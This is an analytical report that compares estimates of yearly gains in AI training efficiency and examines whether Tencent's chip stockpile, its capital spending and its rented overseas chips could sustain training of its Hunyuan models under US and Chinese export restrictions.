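Individual tests are also a poor yardstick over long periods, since most go from too hard to too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 tests into one scale. They gave each of 179 models a capability and each test a difficulty, and chose the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. Models that had taken several tests tied the easy ones to the hard ones. They then assumed that

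capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Efficiency therefore grew by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of about four times a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives about twenty. The intervals across the families run from 1 to 50. As a direct check, the researchers sorted models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute used to reach each band. The median gain was about ten times a year, but gains in individual bands ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers trust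 this method less.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, applies a similar direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median efficiency gain across capability levels was 16× a year, the weighted average was 60×, and the gain at one level was 30,000×. The post's forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

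### The newest estimates are mostly lower

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers. Across 809 models, shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

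In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment instead of comparing existing models. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of only about 15, compared with 44 if the two savings had multiplied. Over six years, the combined saving is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year.

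| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | loss on two text collections | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, statistical model | mostly recent models | capability on a joint scale | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same, direct check | mostly recent models | narrow band on that scale | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | score on an index of ten tests | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 |
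| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | score on one knowledge test | 3.5 | not given per year |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 | not given |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | score on ten easy tests, small models | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The narrow range in the last row reflects only noise within the experiment. It doesn't cover the choice of recipes and datasets, which Patel and Han say affects the result considerably.

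### Why the published range runs from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI development, gives the published range for efficiency gains as 3 to 60 times a year. The two ends measure different things. The 3 is the 2024 baseline, which covers pre-training up to 2023. The 60 is MIRI's weighted average, which includes post-training and therefore the roughly tenfold saving from reasoning methods.

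MIRI also measures catching up, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Distillation helps developers catch up, and the estimate leaves out the teacher model's compute. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. Followers do save compute this way, but their savings don't show how fast the leaders would improve with the same chips.

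Small samples make these estimates less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Efficiency also varies so much between individual models that it can obscure any trend. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for the date, a developer's efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of their compute as its inefficient ones (at the 10th).

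Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised two further objections. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests. Reasoning models also do well partly by using more compute when they answer, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training compute.

Some estimates of efficiency gains agree only by coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a gain of 3.22 times a year, close to the 2024 baseline, but derives it from the falling price of using open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this price trend reflects gains in inference, mostly from distillation, and so doesn't confirm estimates of training efficiency.

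Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A simpler comparison in the essay supports a gain of at least several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a general knowledge exam, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. For a company like Tencent, a threefold yearly gain is a reasonable assumption for pre-training, and tenfold is plausible while post-training methods are still improving quickly. Sixtyfold is believable only when the company is copying others to reach a level they have already passed.

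### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain every year would make methods a million times more efficient in six years, roughly the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two designs don't look different enough for that. One explanation is better data, as Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) before Patel and Han tested the idea. Another is that some innovations save more compute in larger models, so a developer whose training runs grow every year becomes more efficient even without new inventions.

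*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second explanation by removing innovations one at a time from a small transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models. The researchers swapped out one component, such as the method for marking word positions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects.

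The researchers then repeated the comparison at different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Modern transformers kept a steady lead over early ones as size increased. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. Correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and tokens, which also matters more in large runs, multiplied that gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

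Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with about four times as much compute. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A company with a fixed stock of computing power gets none of that 63% gain, so applying the historical rate to its future progress is probably too optimistic.

Two separate lines of work at small scale suggest a much slower rate of efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 76 times over the eleven years to 2023, or about 1.5 times a year, including rough allowances for data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts. Patel and Han get a similar rate of 1.57 times a year, although they studied a different period.

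The large-scale result depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the models they are meant to explain. The work also leaves out post-training. Tencent already has the benefit of the transformer at the size of its current runs and would keep it if its compute stopped growing, but it would then gain less from future innovations of the same kind. If one depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did, a developer with a tenth of another's compute would gain 2.2 times less from it.

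Better data, by contrast, may help companies with smaller training runs more than their rivals. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for poor text, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Heavy filtering also shrinks the dataset, which forces a large run to repeat it. But most of Patel and Han's datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve the data only so much.

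### What it takes to find a better method

Discovering these gains takes experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP for every model trained in the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the chips from their number and type.

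Many innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips. Eight H800s at 25% utilisation could repeat them in under six hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no arithmetic, because they compute the same result faster and need only a short test. Some of those tests still take many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data structures among chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

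About half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2's training, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of research in China. However, the count weights every innovation equally and covers only published successes. It leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed which ideas still helped in large models. For example, the transformer took little compute to invent, but nobody could have measured its full value with eight chips.

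The computing power needed to develop these innovations is also rising. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the FLOP used grew 2.5 times a year, and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Ten thousand H800s could do that much computation in five days, so Tencent could run any one such project. A hundred such projects would occupy the same chips for well over a year.

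*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers could replace computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above one if researchers can readily replace computing and near zero if each is of little use without the other. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more computing per employee. Taken at face value, that gives an elasticity of 2.58.

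But models also grew, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero. They have only 27 yearly observations and no clear way to choose between the two economic models. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, far below the ratio that Denain and Wu's figures suggest.

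In the second model, the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute used for its final training run. If a company with a fixed stock of chips changes neither, research can continue at its old pace. If its next language model takes four times as much compute to train, the same research chips can run a quarter as many of these experiments.

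AI models can do some of the research, but not yet enough to make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with human labour and training compute held constant, progress would accelerate on its own only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. Barnett expects researchers with few chips to run smaller trials, stop failures sooner and favour methods that suit small models.

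### Can a follower simply copy?

A company that is behind can use discoveries made by others. It can read papers, train on answers from the leaders' models, study models with published weights, and hire the leaders' staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these routes could make up for a tenfold gap in compute and concludes that they probably can't.

Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4×10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used, though the OpenAI figure is close to a guess.

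If a delay of this kind and the rate of efficiency gains both stay constant, the follower always needs the same multiple of the leader's compute to get the same result. For example, if a follower needs seven months to work out a method and three more to train a model with it, its methods are ten months old. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower needs 2.5 times as much compute as the leader. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it needs 6.8 times as much.

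Epoch AI's main objection is that leading labs can copy too. They read DeepSeek's papers, can test what they find on more chips, and hire from smaller rivals. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. If copying could replace experiments, MiniMax and Z.ai would not still be paying for so many of them.

Mertens and colleagues provide further evidence that methods don't spread completely. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others, and no developer would be consistently more efficient than the rest if all had the same methods. At the frontier, greater training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, so good methods help a follower most when it builds small, cheap models.

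Training on a leader's answers is the route that most clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Only about 4 billion tokens of text were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude may have yielded 100 billion. But small models trained this way perform much worse than the leader. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Leaders can also block such use or keep their best models to themselves, and the follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

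### A frozen stock against one that triples

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides the roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute at the frontier into factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more investment and 3 from efficiency. A company that can't add chips gets only the efficiency gain. The table compares two companies that start with equal stocks of chips and have equally good methods throughout. One keeps its stock constant and the other triples it every year, and both always use the same share of their stock for the final run.

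| Years | Frozen, efficiency ×3 | Tripling, efficiency ×3 | Frozen, efficiency ×10 | Tripling, efficiency ×10 | Gap in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 1,000 | 27,000 | 27 |

The frozen company makes a lot of progress in absolute terms. At the slower rate, three years of better methods help it as much as having 27 times as many chips at the start would have. The gap between the two companies is the same at either rate, because both benefit equally from better methods.

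Faster progress does shorten the delay. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years the frozen company needs three more years to reach the level its rival has already reached. If it improves tenfold a year, the company needs 17 months. In general, the delay after t years is t · ln 3 / ln r, where r is the yearly efficiency gain. A one-off fourfold saving from distillation would cancel about 15 months' growth in the gap.

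Assuming equal methods favors the company with frozen compute. If a lack of chips for experiments cut its yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 2-fold while its rival kept the full 3-fold gain, the gap after three years would be 91-fold instead of 27-fold. The gap might still widen if both companies had equal access to new methods. A single innovation that depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did would give a rival with 27 times the compute an efficiency gain 3.1 times as large, widening the gap to about 85-fold.

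## Did Tencent's chips last as long as it said they would?

From 2023 to 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, repeatedly told investors that the company had enough chips to keep training its models. Tencent has released five new flagship generations since he first said so, and by that count he was right. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because he never said how large the models would be. Tencent also kept adding chips in the meantime, though not fast enough to triple its stock every year.

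### What Lau told investors

Lau made his first forecast in November 2023, a month after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. Deng quotes him in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* as saying that Tencent could continue developing Hunyuan "for at least a couple more generations". According to the South China Morning Post, he also said that Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and would look for a Chinese source of training chips. He evidently expected the stock to become too small eventually.

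In May 2025 a UBS analyst asked about high-end chips and US trade policy. Lau replied that Tencent should have enough of them for "a few more generations", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. This time he gave a reason, saying that American companies believed in what they called the scaling law, the idea that models improve predictably with more training compute. He said Tencent was moving away from that and getting very good results from smaller clusters of chips.

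By August 2025 the concern was Nvidia's H20 chip, because Chinese regulators had summoned the company over possible security flaws in it. *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* (Li, 2025) quotes Lau as saying that Tencent had enough chips for "training and continuous upgrade of our existing models". This was a weaker assurance than it seems, since upgrades need far less computing than new flagships. Later accounts have exaggerated it. ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Russian report from November 2026, says Tencent claimed to have enough chips for several years of training, but the words Li quotes mention no length of time.

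Lau also said in August 2025 that Tencent would spend "in the right tempo", which suggested that it was choosing to limit its spending. Three months later, management told investors that capital spending for 2025 would be lower than its earlier guidance. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the shortfall to the availability of AI chips, not to a change of strategy. On the same call, Lau said Tencent had enough chips for its own needs. In March 2026, he confirmed that chip shortages had kept 2025 investment below plan.

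Tencent's tone changed in November 2026, after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), Lau said the restrictions would affect training and that the next model might take longer to release, but he did not say how much longer.

### Counting the generations

In the table, as earlier, a generation means a new flagship built on newly trained parameters. The table leaves out TurboS after the first row because Tencent had launched it in February 2025.

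| Date of statement | What the chips were to cover | New generations since then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | at least a couple more generations | 5 (Hunyuan-Large, TurboS, Hunyuan 2.0, Hy3, Hy4) |
| May 2025 | a few more generations | 3 (Hunyuan 2.0, Hy3, Hy4) |
| August 2025 | training and upgrades of existing models | 3 (the same) |
| November 2025 | Tencent's own needs | 3 (the same) |

The count could be six instead of five if Hunyuan-Turbo, whose size Tencent has not published, had newly trained parameters. Counting the previews and final versions of Hy3 and Hy4 separately would add two more. Tencent's own numbering gives only three new generations since 2023, because Tencent called the previous version Hy2 when it launched Hy3 preview. The first of those three took more than two years to arrive. Three is still more than a couple, and about what most people would mean by a few.

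Some of these models are little help in judging the forecasts. Hunyuan 2.0 came out within weeks of the November 2025 statement, so Tencent must have already done most of its training. Lau could already see that model when he spoke, so only Hy3 and Hy4 are real tests of what he said that month.

Tencent's record is much less impressive when measured by the computing used for training. If Tencent trained Hy4 on 20 trillion tokens, as assumed before, pre-training took 5.9×10^24 FLOP, about five times the minimum estimate for the first Hunyuan model three years earlier. That increase amounts to little more than one generation if each generation uses four times the computing of the one before, as in the earlier examples.

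### Small runs on a large stock

Tencent's pre-training runs have been small enough for its 2023 chips to handle all of them. Pre-training all five generations comes to 2.0×10^25 FLOP under the 6ND formula, assuming 20 trillion tokens for the three models whose token counts Tencent hasn't published. The 50,000 H800s that Omdia estimates Tencent had could do that in about 19 days at 25% utilisation. At 40 trillion tokens for those three models, it would take 30 days. Both times are far shorter than the three years between Lau's first statement and the final release of Hy4.

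Including experiments doesn't change the answer, even though they take more chip time than final runs. If final runs made up only a tenth of research computing, the low end of what Denain and Wu found elsewhere, all the research behind the five generations would have occupied the 50,000 chips for about half a year, leaving five-sixths of the chip time for everything else.

Post-training is harder to judge, because the newest models need much more of it and it uses chips inefficiently. If Hy4's post-training took as much compute as its pre-training but ran at 5% utilisation, it would have needed 28 days on the 50,000 H800s, compared with 5.5 days for pre-training. That would still fit between Tencent's releases.

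Omdia may have overestimated Tencent's 2023 stock of chips, but even a much smaller stock would have been enough to pre-train Hy4. A company with 14,000 H800s, less than a third of Omdia's estimate, could pre-train the model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days using a fifth of its chips.

If Tencent had kept up with the frontier, its training runs would have grown fivefold a year from the first Hunyuan model. Again allowing 100 days per run, they would have outgrown a fifth of the 50,000 chips by the summer of 2025, and by September 2026 one run would have taken 140 days on the whole stock. Lau's remark about smaller clusters therefore described what had to happen for his forecast to come true, and the next two flagships did have fewer active parameters.

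Tencent didn't stick to that approach for long. At the launch of Hy3 preview in April 2026, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the company was continuously scaling up its pre-training and reinforcement learning. Hy4 followed with more than twice as many active parameters. Investors can't tell from a forecast made for small models in May 2025 how long the same chips will last for larger ones.

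### What Tencent bought in the meantime

Tencent's spending barely changed from 2024 to 2025, then rose very quickly. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters of 2026, and its third-quarter results give the next quarter's.

| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 77 | – |
| 2025 | about 79 | about +3% |
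| First quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | +16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | +176% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | +527% |

In the first nine months of 2026, Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan, more than in the previous two years combined. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it went from 102.4 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt.

Some reports give 65.1 billion yuan for the third quarter instead of 81.4 billion. UA.News' *Chinese tech company Tencent warns of AI model delay*, for example, calls the smaller figure capital expenditure and says it rose 225%. The 81.4 billion is capital expenditure as Tencent defines it, which covers investment in computer equipment, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property. The 65.1 billion is the cash Tencent paid for capital expenditure during the quarter. am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍* lists it as a payment in its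 cash-flow breakdown, alongside payments for media content and leases.

Capital expenditure and payments differ because Tencent typically pays its server suppliers 60 days after delivery. Management gave that explanation a year earlier, when payments of 20 billion yuan exceeded capital expenditure of 13 billion, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. The 225% increase is also consistent with the payment figures, since 65.1 billion is 225% more than 20 billion. The capital expenditure figure, 81.4 billion, is better for estimating how much equipment Tencent added.

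Neither figure includes Tencent's advance payments for computing, which were larger. Free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and The Standard reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without these payments, so they came to 86 billion yuan. The same calculation gives 51.4 billion for the second quarter. Tencent records the payments under operating cash flow, while companies normally record advance payments for equipment as investment. This suggests that Tencent is paying to use computing hardware that somebody else owns, but it describes the payments only as prepayments for "compute procurement".

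Much of this money came too late for Hy4. Tencent released the preview on 29 August, so the model's pre-training must have ended before most of the third-quarter equipment arrived. The prepayments may take even longer to become computing power. During the first half of 2026, Tencent's long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets rose from 24.5 billion to 91.2 billion yuan. Companies usually put a payment in that category when they expect to wait more than a year before using what they paid for.

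Depreciation gives a better idea of how much equipment was already running, because it spreads the cost of equipment over its working life and starts only when the equipment is ready for use. Tencent's depreciation of property and equipment rose 57% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, and 64% in the third quarter. The number of chips probably rose by less, because the figure also covers buildings and ordinary servers, and Lau says equipment prices have been high this year. Still, Tencent clearly had more computing power when it trained Hy3 and Hy4 than when Lau spoke in May 2025.

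Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported in November 2025 that Tencent was also using A100 and H100 chips overseas for its cloud and gaming businesses. UA.News names Tencent among the companies that rented computing power in foreign data centres. It is unknown how much of this computing power went into training Hunyuan.

Tencent added to its stock of chips, so we can't tell from its record how long a fixed stock would last. But the arithmetic for the 2023 chips suggests that it didn't need the additions for pre-training. They probably mattered more for answering users, which kept the H800s free for research.

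### A new team

Tencent's releases sped up as its models grew, whereas they would have slowed if chips had set the pace. Fourteen months passed between the first Hunyuan model and Hunyuan-Large, whose final training run would have taken the 50,000 H800s only about two days. Hunyuan 2.0 came a little over nine months after TurboS. Hy3 preview followed less than five months later, and Hy4 preview 18 weeks after that.

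Tencent changed who ran the work on Hunyuan, and how, between its slow releases and its fast ones. In November 2025, Tencent (2025) announced that it was upgrading the foundation model's team and architecture, on the same day that Lau told analysts the company had enough chips. By Tencent's own account, then, the model needed changes that more chips would not have provided.

Yao joined Tencent in December 2025 and took charge of both the Hunyuan language model and the infrastructure for training and running it. He had worked at OpenAI on Operator and Deep Research, two early agent products. Tencent began rebuilding its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning in February 2026. The first model from the new systems, Hy3 preview, appeared in late April.

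At a company event in June, Yao told Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, that he wanted solid pre-training first because improvements there help with every later task (Sinica Podcast, *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, 2026). For post-training, he thought testing models on the right problems mattered most. He said Chinese developers tended to chase places on public leaderboards, while Tencent should build its tests from real work in its products. Previews helped with this because users found basic faults that leaderboards missed.

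None of that requires many more chips. Hy3 did much better at coding than the larger Hunyuan 2.0, which fits his account. Pony Ma, the chief executive, was blunter earlier in 2026, when he compared Tencent's previous AI efforts to a ship full of leaks, according to Boursorama's *Tencent : croissance ralentie du chiffre d'affaires au 3T* (2026).

This story calls for caution because a new head of research and the executives who hired him would all like the turnaround to be his doing. Yao also said that the foundations of a model most need ample resources and the right way of working. The team changed just as the amount of equipment was growing, so the two effects are hard to separate. Hy3 needed good engineering but probably no more pre-training compute than TurboS, so the new team likely explains most of its improvement. Hy4 was a bigger job, and the extra chips may have mattered more.

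On balance, Tencent's chips lasted because its training runs didn't need many of them. The runs grew slowly, partly by choice and partly because the organisation wasn't ready to make good use of larger ones. Because training needed little and took priority over cloud customers, Lau could call the stock sufficient in the same year that chip shortages held back investment and cloud sales.

### Why would the next model be late?

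Lau's warning in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with so much spare capacity. If 10,000 H800s could pre-train Hy4 in four weeks, losing access to chips abroad shouldn't delay a similar model by much.

Tencent most likely wants its next model to be larger than Hy4. A training run four times as large as Hy4's would occupy the same 10,000 chips for 110 days, and one ten times as large would take nine months. Tencent had also arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle before that deal collapsed. If each was at least as fast as an H100, the lease would have more than doubled Tencent's estimated stock. A company that plans for that much computing and doesn't get it has to make its next model smaller, wait longer or find other chips, even if its old chips work as well as ever.

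Experiments could also be the bottleneck. Larger final runs need larger trial runs and more post-training. Serving WorkBuddy's ten million daily users also takes some of the same chips, though Lau didn't mention this. According to ServerNews, he said Hy4's training had been very efficient and that its successor would probably take longer for now.

According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, large stockpiles of Nvidia chips should soften the effect of the controls on Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. That is probably right about survival, since Tencent can keep training models of Hy4's size for as long as its chips work. But the stockpile helps much less with catching up to American developers.

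Lau now forecasts that once Tencent finishes the data centres it is paying for in 2026 and 2027, it can use them to train successive generations of models, and that its finances should improve markedly from 2028. He also said that computing efficiency in training and inference doubles every year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips would deliver four times as much effective compute every two years if training runs stayed the same size. To keep close to its recent pace, Tencent would have to buy more chips, lengthen its runs or accept smaller steps between generations.

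### How much is an executive's word worth?

Lau made all these statements to analysts who advise investors, usually just after bad news about chips. Saying that Tencent was running out of chips would have hurt its share price and perhaps its ability to hire. He also had to avoid saying anything false, since misleading investors can have legal consequences. Phrases such as "a few more generations" are reassuring and almost impossible to prove wrong, because a company can always train another generation by making the model small.

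His admissions deserve more weight. Telling investors that shortages had held back cloud sales and spending did not obviously benefit Tencent, so those statements are probably true. The November 2026 warning is harder to judge. It was unwelcome news, but Tencent blamed Washington and a rule that, as Lau pointed out, affects every Chinese developer. Tencent could use that explanation even if Hy4's successor is late for some other reason.

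Better evidence would require numbers that Tencent has never disclosed. It hasn't published how many chips it owns or rents, which types they are, or how it divides them between training and inference. Nor has it said how much of its capital expenditure goes on chips, or what its prepayments have bought. Lau has never said what he counts as a generation. Tencent hasn't even disclosed how many tokens it used to train Hunyuan 2.0, Hy3 and Hy4.

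DeepSeek published the type of chip, number of chips and chip-hours used to train its V3 model. The same details for Hy4 would show whether its training used a small part of Tencent's chips, as the estimates here suggest, or most of them.

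## Can rented or Chinese-made chips fill the gap?

To train a model much larger than Hy4, Tencent would have to buy more American chips, rent them abroad or use Chinese ones. By December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had together stopped almost all purchases of advanced American chips, and a new US rule threatened the rentals.

### What Chinese companies can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made weaker versions that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits.

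| Chip | Peak speed compared with an H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about a third | illegal without a licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | the same, with slower links | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 15% | US restrictions from April 2025, lifted that summer; Beijing halted most purchases in August 2025 |
| H200 | the same, with more memory | US licences possible since January 2026; Beijing has let in small numbers |

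Since 2025 Beijing has often been stricter than Washington. In August 2025 regulators told Chinese companies to stop ordering more of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. New data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese chips, and regulators reportedly barred ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres.

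American and Chinese rules both restrict China's access to Nvidia's H200 chip. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. BIS would consider each application separately, and China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each. But TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) reports that Chinese customs told agents the chips could not enter the country in the same week that the American terms came out.

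Washington later allowed ten companies, including Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Tencent has received about 10,000. The other 65,000 would have raised its estimated stock of 94,000 H100-equivalents by more than two-thirds. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission.

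Nvidia is unlikely to ship more H200s to China soon. On 17 November 2026 it said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping H200s or related chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in China in the previous quarter, which would be about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each.

### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. BIS had advised that export rules don't apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia filled up with American chips, which Chinese companies rented.

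ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, they make up a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April it estimated the overall share at more than a third. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ServerNews reports that the same forecast had rented computing growing from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

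Rented chips have probably mattered even more for flagship models than those shares suggest. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. He did not list Tencent, but it had been renting chips too.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion to rent Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia from Datasection, a Japanese data centre operator. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites a Datasection filing that prices a B200, a Blackwell chip, at $3.09 per hour on a three-year contract with an unnamed customer. At that price, $1.2 billion would rent about 15,000 B200s for three years. By the US government's measure of chip speed,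 they equal about 34,000 H100s, more than a third of Tencent's estimated stock. This estimate is rough because the filing may concern another customer or only part of the deal.

The Oracle lease would have been much larger. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), Tencent agreed earlier in 2026 to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centres for five years. The reported price was about $7 billion, with about 30% paid upfront. Neither company confirmed the deal, and nobody has published the chip model, the countries or the start date.

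Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years is $1.60 per chip-hour, while an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $2.80 an hour in August. Tom's Hardware therefore thinks the chips are more likely to be H100s or H200s than Blackwells. The upfront payment would have been around 14 billion yuan, about a tenth of what Tencent prepaid for computing in the second and third quarters of 2026, so most of those prepayments must have gone to other suppliers.

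Oracle cancelled the lease before the new US rule came out. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* cites a Financial Times report that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, and that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not confirm either claim.

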